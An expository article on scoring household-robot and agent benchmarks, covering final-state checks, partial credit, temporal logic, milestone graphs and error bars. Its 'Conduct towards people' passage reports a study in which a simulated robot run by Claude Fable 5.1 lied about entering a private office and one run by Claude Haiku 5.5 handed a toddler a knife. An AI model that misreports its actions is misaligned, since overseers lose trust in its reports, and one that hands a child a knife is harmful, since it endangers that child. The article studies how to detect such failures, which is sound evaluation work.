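In 2026 the organizers kept the 50 chores and added 50 more, raised the number of houses from three to seven, and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the average human time. A paper by He and colleagues, whose team IF1001 came second, gives the official results on the hidden arrangements, now 20 per chore.

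| 2026 rank | Team | Full success | Q-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | 48.2% | 0.683 |
| 2 | IF1001 | 41.2% | 0.615 |
| 3 | Cyber | 39.6% | 0.596 |
| 4 | Anyverse | 32.0% | 0.498 |
| 5 | Autolab | 30.9% | 0.495 |
| 6 | XYRobot | 28.9% | 0.484 |

The best success rate almost quadrupled in a year. IF1001 scored 0.588 on the 50 old chores, compared with 0.261 for the 2025 winner, so easier new chores do not explain the gain. Both scores come from public arrangements that entrants could use for their own tests. IF1001 had less time per chore.

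Scores on public arrangements may not carry over to hidden ones. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the method that Anyverse entered, reports in its abstract a Q-score of 0.641 and 45.4% full success on the public arrangements of all 100 chores. The official figures on the hidden arrangements are 0.498 and 32.0%. Tuning on the public arrangements could account for part of the gap, and the version the organizers tested may have differed from the one in the paper. IF1001 had hardly any gap, scoring 0.613 on public arrangements and 0.615 on hidden ones.

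The same policy can also get different results from the same arrangement, because the simulator is not fully deterministic. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) updates, the organizers therefore forbid teams from running an arrangement several times and submitting the best result. When He and colleagues picked the best result for each arrangement from all their past evaluations, their Q-score rose from 0.613 to 0.891 and their success rate from 40.9% to 79.5%.

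Averages over 100 chores are fairly stable. IF1001's overall Q-score was 0.605, 0.617 and 0.619 in three rounds of testing. Its score for cooking bacon varied much more in the same rounds, at 0.229, 0.671 and 0.443, so a single chore's score from ten rollouts is a poor measure of how good the robot is at that chore.

### Any route, but only to a listed end

A final-state check ignores the route, so a robot can put the mixer away first or last, or drop it and pick it up again, without losing points. The 2026 rules let entrants bring their own robot design, and scoring particular movements would be awkward across different designs. On 60 chores where He and colleagues compared times, the successful rollouts of IF1001's robot took 211 seconds on average with the faster of two control methods, against 313 seconds for the human demonstrations it learned from.

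The drawback of this freedom is that work earns credit only if it satisfies a goal condition. In all three of IF1001's test rounds, the Q-score for turning on a radio equaled the success rate, as expected if the goal has a single condition. A robot that reaches the radio but fails to switch it on scores zero, the same as a robot that never leaves its starting place. At picking up toys, by contrast, IF1001 scored between 0.417 and 0.500 without completing any rollout. How informative partial credit is therefore depends on how many separate results a chore has, which may not match how many difficult steps it takes.

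End states that the designer did not list are a harder problem. In the cold-drink table, the agent that puts iced water in the person's hand scores 2/3, the same as the agent that forgets the ice, and the success rate counts both as failures. The designer can add "glass in hand" as a third option, and the maximum in the formula will handle it correctly, but the designer has to think of it first. The score can also be too high. A cold can on the desk scores 1 even if it is leaking onto the person's papers.

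A score based only on the final state cannot detect a mistake in the order of steps if the mistake leaves no trace. Suppose the person wants the desk wiped before the glass goes down. The final state contains a clean desk and a glass, and it may look the same if the robot put the glass down first and wiped around it. Temporal logic, a notation for conditions on how events unfold over time, can express the requirement, but a list of final conditions cannot. Other ordering mistakes lower the score, but the score doesn't show that order was the cause. Rasouli and colleagues saw the 2025 winner's robot pick up an object in each hand before opening the cabinet they were meant for. The Q-score records only that the objects are missing from the cabinet. To find the causes of failure, the researchers had eight robotics experts review 500 video recordings, and failed grasps affected more tasks than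 any other kind of error.

### Dropped mixers and chopping boards

Rasouli and colleagues object to the Q-score mainly because it doesn't penalize damage done during the task. In one example from the kitchen chore, the robot puts all three appliances in the cabinet but drops the mixer first and leaves the cabinet open. It scores 3/4, the same as if it hadn't dropped the mixer. If it had also closed the cabinet, it would have scored 1.

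They propose a safety Q-score, which multiplies each goal condition by two further values:

$$sQ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \, p_i \, h_i$$

The value $p_i$ is 0 if an object that should stand upright, such as a kettle, ends up tilted by more than 30 degrees. The value $h_i$ is 0 if the robot dropped or mishandled a critical object, such as an electrical appliance or a plate. The dropped mixer therefore gets no credit, which lowers the score to 2/4. Tilt can be measured from the final state, but detecting a drop also requires the trajectory.

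On 20 chores of moderate difficulty, the change lowered the 2025 winner's average from 0.256 to 0.239 and Comet's from 0.192 to 0.173. On the kitchen chore, Comet fell from 0.200 to 0.050. The average effect was small even though the winner mishandled target objects in 17 of the 20 chores, partly because many of these accidents also caused the goal condition to fail, and a failed condition has no points to lose. The robots also often failed to grasp or reach objects, so they had fewer chances to drop them.

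A second proposal adds a condition for each object that is not part of the goal, such as the chopping board. The condition fails if the object falls or moves more than 10 centimetres, and it counts towards the score along with the original conditions. This brings back the problem of free points, because an untouched chopping board satisfies its condition from the start. On the cabbage-cooking task, the 2025 winner achieved none of the goal, yet under this proposal its score rose from 0 to 0.389. A robot that never moved would have scored 0.556, since it would not have knocked anything over. Deducting points for accidents would avoid this, and so would using them as a multiplier, as the first proposal does.

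The original BEHAVIOR benchmark addressed this problem differently, by measuring "disarrangement" alongside the Q-score. Disarrangement is how far the agent displaced objects and how many of their states it changed, for example by leaving a stove on. The rules of the two challenges omit these measures and use their secondary metrics (simulated time, distance traveled and hand movement) only to break ties.

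### Conduct towards people

How an agent treats people may leave even less of a trace in the final state. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five Claude models in control of a simulated robot in six everyday situations designed to bring out failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had.

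A final-state check could catch the knife if the designer had required that no child ends up with one. The robot would get full marks if the goal were only that the knife is with the person who asked for it. The denial is harder to catch, because the furniture in the office is in the same place whether or not the robot tells the truth about its visit. Detecting it requires a record of where the robot went and what it said.

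## Scoring subtasks that depend on each other

Order matters in a task for two reasons. Sometimes the person wants a particular order, as with the desk that had to be wiped before the glass was set down. More often the order is physically necessary, since a robot cannot take a can out of a fridge before opening it. A designer who wants to score progress along the way has to write these dependencies down, but risks writing down too many, because a step that most agents take first may not have to come first.

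### One formula for many routes

Linear temporal logic treats a rollout as a sequence of states. The formula $\mathbf{F}A$, read "eventually A", is true if A holds now or at some later moment. A simple version of "A then B" is $\mathbf{F}(A \land \mathbf{F}B)$, where $\land$ means "and". This formula is true if A holds at some moment and B holds at that moment or later.

For the desk, this version has a hole. A robot that puts the glass on a dirty desk and wipes around it satisfies "clean, then glass", because both statements are true once it has finished wiping. The designer also has to require a moment when the desk is clean and the glass is not yet on it. With $\lnot$ for "not", the formula becomes

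$$\mathbf{F}\big(\text{clean} \land \lnot\,\text{glass} \land \mathbf{F}\,\text{glass}\big),$$

where "clean" means that the desk is clean and "glass" means that a glass of iced water is on it. If the desk starts out dirty, the formula gives these results:

| What the robot does | Result |
|---|---|
| Wipes the desk, fetches the water, sets it down | Pass |
| Fetches the water, holds it while wiping, sets it down | Pass |
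| Sets the glass down, lifts it off, wipes, puts it back | Pass |
| Sets the glass down and wipes around it | Fail |
| Wipes the desk and puts the glass in the person's hand | Fail |
| Wipes the desk, sets the glass down, then knocks it off | Pass |

The formula does not include the kitchen, so the robot can fetch the glass or the ice first, from anywhere, and the designer doesn't have to list these routes. The last two rows show results the designer may not want. Handing over the glass fails, as it did under the final-state check, unless the designer adds it with an "or". Knocking the glass off passes because "eventually" stays satisfied once the event has happened. A designer who cares where the glass ends up also needs a condition on the final state.

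### The Embodied Agent Interface challenge

*Embodied Agent Interface* (2024), a benchmark for language models that plan household tasks, expresses goals and subgoals as temporal-logic formulas over states and actions. It tests four abilities separately: translating an instruction into a formal goal, breaking a goal into an ordered list of subgoals, writing a sequence of actions, and predicting what an action requires and changes. The model receives the scene as text.

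In the subgoal test, the model supplies the subgoals. The evaluator checks whether the plan runs in a simulator and achieves the goal, without comparing the subgoals with a reference list, so an unusual breakdown that works gets full credit. However, a goal can require a particular action, such as touching an object, and a plan that gets the same result without that action would fail. *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition built on the benchmark, in which about a fifth of the goals in the hidden test set were actions.

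According to the Embodied Agent Interface Challenge (2025) page, the competition's benchmark has 338 tasks in VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and 100 in BEHAVIOR, with goals based on BDDL.

| | VirtualHome: plan runs | VirtualHome: goal achieved | BEHAVIOR: plan runs | BEHAVIOR: goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxisTilted2 (first place) | 91.2% | 78.7% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| SingaX (second) | 89.1% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 79.0% |
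| CtrlAct (third) | 89.9% | 73.3% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| nju-lamda12 (innovation award) | 86.6% | 74.7% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no adaptation | 88.3% | 71.3% | 65.0% | 59.0% |

Comparing the columns gives a rough idea of why Gemini failed. It missed the goal in 41% of BEHAVIOR tasks, mostly because its plan did not run (35% of all tasks). In VirtualHome it missed the goal in 29% of tasks, but its plan failed to run in only 12% of all tasks. The other failed plans ran without error but led to the wrong result. The winning team improved on Gemini by 38 percentage points in BEHAVIOR and by only 7 in VirtualHome, so most of its advantage came from BEHAVIOR, where Gemini's failed plans mostly broke the simulator's rules.

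*Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making* (Pradeep and Sreekala, 2025) describes a loop in which a language model drafts an answer, the official evaluator checks it, and the model tries again using a log of the errors. The organizers had given this evaluator to all entrants, and the loop ran up to eight times per answer. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. One of them, with only 0.6 billion parameters, achieved the goal in 98% of BEHAVIOR's action-sequencing tasks, compared with 72% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

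The test set was hidden and the model had to apply what it had learned to new tasks, so this wasn't cheating. But much of what it had learned was probably how this simulator works. Bao and colleagues point out that people say "put the milk in the fridge" without mentioning walking there, opening the door or having a free hand, whereas the simulator requires all of these. SingaX got 85% on the same test without any training, by turning error logs into written rules, such as opening a closed container before using it, and adding them to the prompt.

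Every valid action also succeeds in the simulator, unlike in a real kitchen. The 98% here does not mean that robots can do household chores. The winner of that year's BEHAVIOR Challenge had a 12.4% success rate, though on different tasks. Nor does the 98% mean that household planning is solved, since the same team reached 82.6% in VirtualHome using a 32-billion-parameter model and a second model to check its answers. A test that changed the rules, for example by giving the robot one hand instead of two, would help to separate planning skill from familiarity with the evaluator.

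### Dependency graphs in MineExplorer

A trajectory either satisfies a temporal-logic formula or doesn't, so the formula alone gives no partial credit. A dependency graph keeps the order but makes each step a separate item to score. Its nodes are subtasks, and an arrow from A to B means the agent must finish A before B.

In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 813 tasks with such graphs in Minecraft, a video game where players explore, dig and build in a world of blocks. Each task has one to four subtasks. The instructions leave out some prerequisites, so an agent told to mine a certain block may have to work out that it needs a tool first.

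The researchers wanted to test general reasoning and not knowledge of the game. They took 3,382 small tasks from an earlier benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether someone who had never played Minecraft could work out each one. Hunting a sheep stayed in and brewing a healing potion went out, which left 1,497 tasks. Five agents, all run by the same model, then combined these into longer tasks:

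- The task selector received ten random candidates, chose up to four that fit together, drew the graph and wrote the instruction.
- The scene designer built the surroundings in the game and checked them in screenshots.
- The milestone agent wrote a rule for detecting each subtask.
- The Minecraft expert looked for steps that needed obscure game knowledge.
- The validator looked for circular dependencies, arrows without a good reason, and rules that were impossible to meet or already true at the start.

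The agents criticized and revised the draft until its parts were complete and correctly formatted. Human reviewers then decided whether to keep it.

The milestone rules check the game state after every step the agent takes. They are simple, and each handles some unforeseen routes better than others.

| Subtask | Rule | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Mine, craft or pick up an item | The item is in the agent's inventory | Little, if any source of the item is acceptable |
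| Kill a creature | No creature of that type remains in a large box around the site | The creature leaves the box alive, and the agent gets credit |
| Place or build something | Enough blocks of the right type are in a small box | The agent builds somewhere else and gets no credit |
| Find something | The agent is near it, by default within 16 blocks, and roughly facing it | A wall blocks the view, and the agent gets credit anyway |
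| Go somewhere | The agent is inside a box | The box is too small or too large |

The inventory rule is the most tolerant, since it counts coal whether the agent mined it or found it. But an agent that takes a shortcut can still score lower, because the milestone score is the fraction of the graph's milestones met. In one task, the agent must mine coal and then trade with a villager for an iron helmet. An agent that traded something else for the helmet would complete the task but meet only one of the two milestones.

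Human reviewers accepted 78% of the tasks that the five agents produced and 44% of those from a single agent doing all the work. To pass, a task needed a sound graph, a scene rated at least 4 out of 5 and a correct rule for every milestone. The table shows acceptance rates by number of steps and the results of Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model tested, on the accepted tasks.

| Steps | Accepted, five agents | Accepted, single agent | Claude: milestones met | Claude: tasks completed |
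|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| 2 | 84% | 56% | 57% | 33% |
| 3 | 69% | 27% | 55% | 21% |
| 4 | 66% | 27% | 53% | 12% |

The fall from 89% to 66% is about what we would expect if each added step brought its own chance of a scoring mistake. If each step independently had a 0.89 probability of being sound, 63% of four-step tasks would be sound. Without human review, about a third of a benchmark's longest tasks would have faulty scoring.

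Reviewers judged each task from a video of Claude Opus 4.6 attempting it, so they would not notice a rule that wrongly fails a route Claude did not take. The same model had also filtered the small tasks and written the scenes and rules. Ju and colleagues argue that fixed rules and human review reduce any resulting bias, which is plausible for obvious errors but less so for routes that only a different model would try.

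On tasks with two or more steps, Claude met 55% of milestones and completed 24% of tasks. As tasks went from two steps to four, its milestone rate hardly changed, but its completion rate fell by almost two thirds. Claude got about halfway through tasks regardless of their length, so the steady milestone rate doesn't mean it was nearly as good at long tasks as at short ones.

Ju and colleagues also use the milestones for credit assignment, labelling each one with the abilities it requires and crediting every listed ability when an agent meets the milestone. On multi-step tasks Claude scored 59% for perception, 57% for action and 52% for reasoning, and the researchers conclude that models perceive better than they reason. The scores do not quite support this, because an agent that works out the right plan but walks past the target also loses credit for reasoning if the milestone has that label.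 The lower reasoning score could also mean that milestones with a reasoning label are harder. When people examined the milestones Claude had missed, they found that the most common cause was navigation, mainly trouble locating targets in 3D space. Mistaking the goal accounted for only about 10%.

### Prerequisites that hold for any method

A milestone is a true prerequisite if every trajectory that reaches the goal from the given start, under the rules of the task, passes through it. If even one successful trajectory avoids it, the milestone is only part of the usual route. A thousand successful rollouts that all pass through the milestone make it more likely to be a prerequisite, but they don't prove that it is one.

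*EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to define milestones that meet the stricter standard. In its simulated laboratory, an agent uses a robot arm to carry out 35 science experiments. In 30 of them it must determine a quantity, such as the focal length of a lens, and in the other five it must build or adjust something to work as well as possible. The agent receives a goal but no procedure, so the designers could not score it against a list of expected steps. They instead defined six nested milestones, L1 to L6, and they score a failed run by the last milestone it met without missing an earlier one.

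In one experiment, a metal strip sticks out from a clamp. The agent has to find the stiffness of the strip, $EI$, and of the clamp, $k_\theta$, by loading the strip with weights and reading a gauge that shows how far the strip sinks. The milestones are as follows.

| Milestone | In the strip experiment |
|---|---|
| L1: the robot acts on the apparatus | It lifts a weight, presses the gauge's zero button or pushes the gauge's carriage. |
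| L2: the apparatus is ready for a measurement | A weight rests on the strip without the robot touching it, and the gauge is in position, for 1.2 seconds. |
| L3: a first valid reading | The agent observes the loaded strip with the gauge legible. |
| L4: enough valid readings | The readings are sufficient to work out both unknowns. |
| L5: a correct, supported result | Both values are within 0.5% and rest on valid readings. |
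| L6: the bench is back in order | The weights are in their rack and nothing is left on the strip. |

The physics shows why L4 is a true prerequisite and not a matter of habit. By standard beam theory, a weight with force $W$ at distance $a$ from the clamp makes the strip sink at distance $x$ (with $x \le a$) by

$$\delta = \frac{W x^2 (3a - x)}{6\,EI} + \frac{W a x}{k_\theta}.$$

The first term is the bending of the strip and the second is the turning of the clamp. One measurement gives only their sum. A heavier weight in the same place increases both terms in proportion, so it gives no new information about either, but moving the weight or the gauge changes their ratio. Any method using this apparatus therefore needs at least two measurements with different ratios. L4 requires only this and lets the agent choose the weights, positions and order.

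The task rules require every result to cite readings from the same run, so an agent cannot get credit for guessing both values. Guesses would also seldom be right, since the best fixed answer would be within tolerance in only 4% of cases on average across the 30 measuring tasks.

In the construction tasks, an agent can succeed without reaching L4, although Gao and colleagues say that any valid method passes L1 to L4. L4 in these tasks usually means that the agent has results for two different designs. In one task the agent chooses the conditions for a chemical reaction, and the researchers calculate that textbook conditions, carried out perfectly, would succeed in 10% of cases. An agent that tried those conditions, got a good yield and stopped would not reach L4, but it would still count as a success because the scoring formula is based on the product and the evidence, not the milestones.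 Comparing designs is still good advice in these tasks, and most successes probably need it.

Nesting also makes L6 depend on L5, even though a robot can tidy the bench whether or not its answer is right. In the measuring tasks, an agent that gives a wrong answer stops at L4 whether it tidies up perfectly or leaves the weights on the strip.

The benchmark's electronic filter task is a good model for scoring unforeseen solutions. The agent has to build a circuit that blocks certain frequencies, and the threshold for success is based on the best circuit of a standard type. The researchers found circuits of other types that worked far better. An agent that builds one of those also succeeds, because the check measures how well the circuit performs, whatever its design.

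### Where runs stop and why they fail

Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41.4% of EmbodiedLab runs, GPT-6 Astra in 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 25.7%. Four other models succeeded in at most 8.6%. The milestones show that the two groups fail at different stages. In about half of the three leaders' failed runs (49% to 56%), the model had collected enough readings but then went wrong in the result or the tidying up. The weaker models failed before that point in 60% to 90% of their runs.

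The researchers traced each failed run to its first decisive error, the earliest mistake that the agent did not correct and that made success impossible. For every model, most of these errors (62% to 80%) were in handling the apparatus. This was true even of the leaders, whose milestone results might suggest that they are good with the robot arm and bad at analysis. Runs that failed only at L6 contributed to this share, because the agent had the right answer but had knocked something over or put it back in the wrong place. A milestone records when a run stopped, but the same kind of error may cause both early and late failures.

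An experiment with three of the models supports the emphasis on handling. On five tasks, the researchers replaced the robot arm with commands that always carried out the requested operation. GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 20% to 90%, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 0% to 80% and Kimi K3's from 0% to 70%. Giving the models written instructions with the method and formulas, but no help with the arm, changed none of the three rates. Success rates on single tasks were all 0%, 50% or 100%, which suggests only two runs per task, but the differences are too large for the small number of runs to matter much.

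### A fixed list of 22 milestones

Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *EviCraft* and wrote down the usual route as a list of 22 milestones. An agent in their Minecraft benchmark starts with nothing and has one hour of game time to advance towards opening the End portal, which leads to the game's final area. The milestones rise in value from holding a log (10 points) through holding an iron pickaxe (130) and a diamond (150) to activating the portal (300). A program checks for each milestone separately, and the score is the value of the highest one the agent has reached.

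A few of the steps are true prerequisites, such as building the frame of an End portal before the portal can be active. Many others are customary. Players normally mine diamonds with an iron pickaxe, but they may also find items in village chests. They normally collect obsidian with a diamond pickaxe to build a portal to the Nether, another region on the way, but they can also form the obsidian in place by pouring lava and cooling it with water, without ever collecting any.

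Because only the highest milestone counts, these shortcuts don't lower an agent's score. An agent that finds a diamond in a chest gets 150 points even if it never had a pickaxe, whereas its score would be lower for each skipped milestone if it were based on the fraction reached. The weakness is that agents get no points for useful work that isn't on the list. For example, opening the End portal also takes ender pearls, but an agent that has gathered plenty of them gets no credit until it crafts them into the next item on the list.

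Yi and colleagues report how often agents left the usual route, which few benchmark papers do. Only one of 600 runs got credit for reaching the diamond stage without the agent ever holding a diamond, so the subtask list described these agents' route well. But the agents had a library of written skills with instructions to dig for diamonds, so the result is weak evidence about agents that work out their own approach.

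An agent can reach a milestone such as "holds a diamond" by a route that the benchmark's designers may not want to reward. In many Minecraft systems, the agent calls a ready-made tool to mine a type of block, and the tool looks up the nearest one in the game's data, even if it is buried and the agent has never seen it. Yi and colleagues ran the same agents with such tools and with tools restricted to what the agent had seen. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash reached the diamond stage in 90% of runs with the unrestricted tools and 32% with the restricted ones. The milestone was the same, but only the runs with restricted tools tested whether the agent could search.

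Agents also get few attempts at late milestones when these depend on earlier ones. With the restricted tools, DeepSeek reached obsidian in 2% of full runs, mostly because it seldom got far enough to try. The researchers therefore ran eleven stages separately and supplied whatever the agent should have had by then, much as Butter-Bench told a robot that it already had the butter. Given a diamond pickaxe, DeepSeek collected ten blocks of obsidian in 8 of 30 attempts. But it made an iron pickaxe in 92% of full runs and in only 15 of 30 separate attempts, where it had less time and a single death ended the run. The success rate at a stage depends on the state in which the agent starts it and on what happens after a mistake, so neither figure measures the agent's general ability at that stage.

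## Combining subtask results into one score

Once a grader has decided which subtasks each rollout completed, the benchmark's designers need a rule for combining those decisions into one score. Their choice of rule can change which of two agents scores higher, even when nobody disputes what either agent did.

Suppose two policies each make ten attempts at the cold-drink task from the first section. The task has four stages: open the fridge, grasp a can, carry it to the study and set it within the person's reach. Policy A delivers the drink in four rollouts and never moves in the other six. In every rollout, Policy B carries the can to the study but then drops it on the floor, out of reach. Their success rates are 40% and 0%.

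### Equal fractions and stopping early

The simplest form of partial credit is the subtask completion rate from the first section, which weights every subtask equally. Policy A scores 0.40, because four of its rollouts earn 1 and six earn 0. Policy B earns 3/4 on every rollout and scores 0.75, so the ranking reverses.

*Eq.Bot* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the progress score used by VLABench, a simulation benchmark for robot arms. The score is the number of target objects grasped plus the number of final conditions satisfied, all divided by the total number of objects and conditions. In a task with one object and one condition, grasping the object earns half the credit.

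A stricter version ends the evaluation at the first failed stage and counts the remaining stages as zero. *EgoHumanoid-V2* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a humanoid robot trained on recordings of people. Each of the four tasks had three stages, so a rollout scored 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. To close a laptop, for example, the robot had to bring its hand above the lid, press down effectively and shut the lid completely.

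Stopping early makes no difference to the scores of policies A and B, since neither completes a stage after failing one. It matters when a robot can complete later stages without completing the earlier ones. *AHA-WAM* (2026), a paper on robot control, includes a desk-tidying task in which the robot puts food on a plate, then a pen and a tool in a basket, then a roll of bags in the basket. A robot that drops the food but puts everything else away would score 2/3 under equal fractions and 0 if the evaluation stopped at the first failure.

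Stopping at the first failed stage also gives early stages more influence on the score. Suppose a robot has a 0.8 probability of completing each of three stages it reaches, and its score is the fraction of stages completed. Its expected score is 0.65. Raising the first probability to 0.9 increases the expected score to 0.73, but raising the last one to 0.9 increases it only to 0.67. The success rate rises from 51% to 58% in both cases.

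Readers can easily mistake such a score for a success rate. Chen and colleagues' robot scored 53.33% at closing the laptop, meaning it completed 32 of 60 stages across 20 rollouts. It could have earned that score by closing the laptop ten times or without ever closing it.

### Weights, retries and collisions

Designers who think some stages matter more than others can give each stage $j$ a weight $w_j$, with the weights adding up to 1. Rollout $i$ then scores $\sum_j w_j s_{ij}$, where $s_{ij}$ is 1 if it completed stage $j$ and 0 otherwise. If the last stage, setting the drink within reach, has a weight of 0.7 and each other stage has 0.1, policy B falls to 0.30 and policy A stays at 0.40. B scores 1 minus the weight of the last stage, so it beats A whenever that weight is below 0.6. A's score is the same under any weights, because each of its rollouts completes either every stage or none.

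Splitting a stage also changes the weights, though less visibly. Suppose the designer divides "open the fridge" into reaching the fridge, gripping the handle and pulling the door open, and weights all six checks equally. Policy B now passes five of the six and scores 0.83, although its behavior hasn't changed.

| Rule | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Full success only | 0.40 | 0 |
| Equal fractions, with or without stopping at the first failure | 0.40 | 0.75 |
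| Last stage worth 70%, the others 10% each | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Equal fractions, with stage one split into three checks | 0.40 | 0.83 |

One remedy is to fix the points for a stage before dividing it. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of tabletop tasks, does this for stages with several tiers of achievement. The robot gets the points for the highest tier it reached, without adding points for the lower tiers. An extra tier then makes the scale finer without making the stage worth more points.

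Subtask weights can give a robot much of the credit for preparation. Deng and colleagues tested a robot arm on putting a white block in a bowl. The arm earned 0.15 for approaching the block, 0.30 for lining up its gripper, 0.20 for grasping the block, 0.15 for moving it towards the bowl and 0.20 for releasing it inside. A robot could earn 45% of the credit without picking up the block, and one version of their system scored 0.45 in all three of its failed rollouts.

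A robot that put the block in the bowl but hit another object on the way scored 0.8 and counted as a failure. Carrying the block to the bowl without releasing it also scores 0.8, so an engineer can't tell from the score whether to work on avoiding obstacles or on releasing the block.

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie et al., 2025) combines weights with a penalty for clumsiness. Its online service tests policies on real robots, and its first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tabletop tasks with ten rollouts each. A rollout can earn up to ten points, which the designers divide among the task's stages. For opening a drawer, they divide the points as follows.

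| Stage | Points | Required for success |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the drawer | 2 | Yes |
| The gripper turns towards the handle | 3 | Yes |
| The drawer is open | 4 | Yes |
| The arm returns to its original position | 1 | No |

The robot loses half a point for each retry, such as going back for a second grasp after missing the first. The tester ends the rollout if the points for a stage become negative or the robot fails more than four retries in a row.

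This score measures both how far the robot got and how smoothly it worked, so a robot that gets further can score lower. A robot that needs four retries at each of the first three stages, but then opens the drawer and returns its arm, earns 4 points, while one that turns neatly towards the handle and then stops earns 5.

The published results appear to include both kinds of case. The policy π0, the predecessor of π0.5, never opened the drawer but scored 50 out of 100. It would get this score if it turned cleanly towards the handle in all ten rollouts and then failed to pull, much as policy B always fails at the last stage. Another policy, CogACT, put a cup on a coaster in 20% of rollouts but scored only 18 points, probably because of retries.

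If the cold-drink stages were worth 2.5 points each, policy B's score would fall from 0.75 to 0.65 with two retries per rollout, and to policy A's 0.40 with seven. Whether this penalty is appropriate depends on the task. A second attempt at grasping a can takes a few seconds, but a second attempt at pouring may mean the robot has already spilled water on the floor.

Table30 scores have risen since the first tests. In 2025, the best policy trained on many tasks together had a success rate of 17.7% and a progress score of 31.3. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) gives 45% and 59.83 for a newer policy of this kind. Even if all its successful rollouts earned full points, its failed ones must have averaged about 27% of the available points.

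### Checks with more than two outcomes

All the rules so far treat each check as passed or failed, apart from the tiers in *UMI-Bench*. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use a weighted average that also accepts values in between. Their benchmark is about software, not robots. Language models work at a computer's command line on 46 long tasks, such as reproducing an experiment or repairing a data-processing program. If a task has $K$ checks, and check $k$ has weight $w_k$ and a result $r_k$ between 0 and 1, the score is

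$$R = \frac{w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}.$$

A check on whether a program runs gives 0 or 1. A check on a reproduced measurement can give 1 if the error is within a tolerance, and less as the error grows. For a game, the result may be the fraction of levels won. The weights are equal by default, but the designers can give the final goal more. They also give little weight to the simple checks the model can see, and most of the weight to harder, hidden ones, so that a model can't score well by tailoring its work to the visible checks.

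The same idea would work for the temperature of a drink. The designer could give full credit up to 8 degrees, none above 20, and linearly decreasing credit in between, so a drink at 14 degrees would earn half. This avoids a sudden loss of credit at a single threshold, but the designer has to decide how much each degree matters.

A benchmark with continuous scores also needs a threshold to report a success rate. Li and colleagues count a task as solved at $R \ge 0.95$. By that standard, the best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks, but it got a perfect score on only nine. Allowing a small numerical error is often sensible, but because the threshold applies to the whole task, a model can also fail a check completely and still pass if that check has at most 5% of the weight. In a kitchen, such a check might be that the robot did not break a glass. A designer can avoid this by making important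 checks compulsory, whatever their weight.

### How length changes the score

Suppose a task has $n$ stages and an agent completes each one with probability $p$ once it gets there, independently of the others. As in the first section, it finishes the task with probability $p^n$. If the evaluation stops at the first failure, the agent gets credit for stage $k$ only if it has completed the first $k$ stages, which has probability $p^k$. The expected score is therefore

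$$\frac{p + p^2 + \dots + p^n}{n}.$$

| Number of stages | Full success, $p=0.8$ | Full success, $p=0.9$ | Partial score, $p=0.8$ | Partial score, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

With ten stages, raising the success rate at each stage from 0.8 to 0.9 more than triples the overall success rate but raises the partial score by only about two thirds. A paper could present either figure as its main result.

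The partial score falls more slowly as tasks get longer, but it still falls. An agent with $p = 0.9$ completes at most nine stages on average before its first failure, however long the task is. Equally reliable agents can therefore score 0.59 on a ten-stage benchmark and 0.81 on a three-stage one. If the agent could attempt every stage regardless of earlier failures, giving each stage an equal fraction of the score would yield 0.90 on average at any length.

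Partial credit is most useful for comparing weak agents. Over ten stages, agents with $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.4$ almost never finish, but their partial scores still differ, at 0.04 and 0.07. Among strong agents, the full success rate shows the larger difference. Raising $p$ from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the full success rate from 0.82 to 0.90 and the partial score from 0.90 to 0.95.

### Forty subtask results from ten rollouts

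Ten rollouts of the cold-drink task produce 40 subtask results, but results from the same rollout are not independent. When policy A doesn't open the fridge, it also fails the other three stages, so one failure appears four times. Subtasks in a rollout also share the lighting, the starting position and the effects of earlier mistakes, such as a bad grip on the can.

The solution is to calculate one score per rollout and measure how much those scores vary. If rollout $i$ scores $x_i$ and the average over $N$ rollouts is $\bar{x}$, the standard error is

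$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{N(N-1)}}.$$

The formula gives 0.16 for policy A. Treating its 40 subtask results as independent would give 0.08, which makes the score look twice as precise as it is. For policy B the formula gives zero because all its rollouts ended in the same way. Its score is still uncertain, since after ten identical rollouts the 95% interval for the share that would end differently is 0% to 31%. Under equal fractions, B leads A by 0.35, with an approximate 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.72, so ten rollouts each are barely enough even for such different policies.

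Chen and colleagues report no error bars. A score of 53% over 20 three-stage rollouts has a standard error of between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on how the completed stages were distributed among the rollouts. Chen and colleagues describe policies trained on recordings of people as comparable to policies trained on robot demonstrations, which scored 63% on the laptop. The data are compatible with both that description and a real advantage for robot demonstrations.

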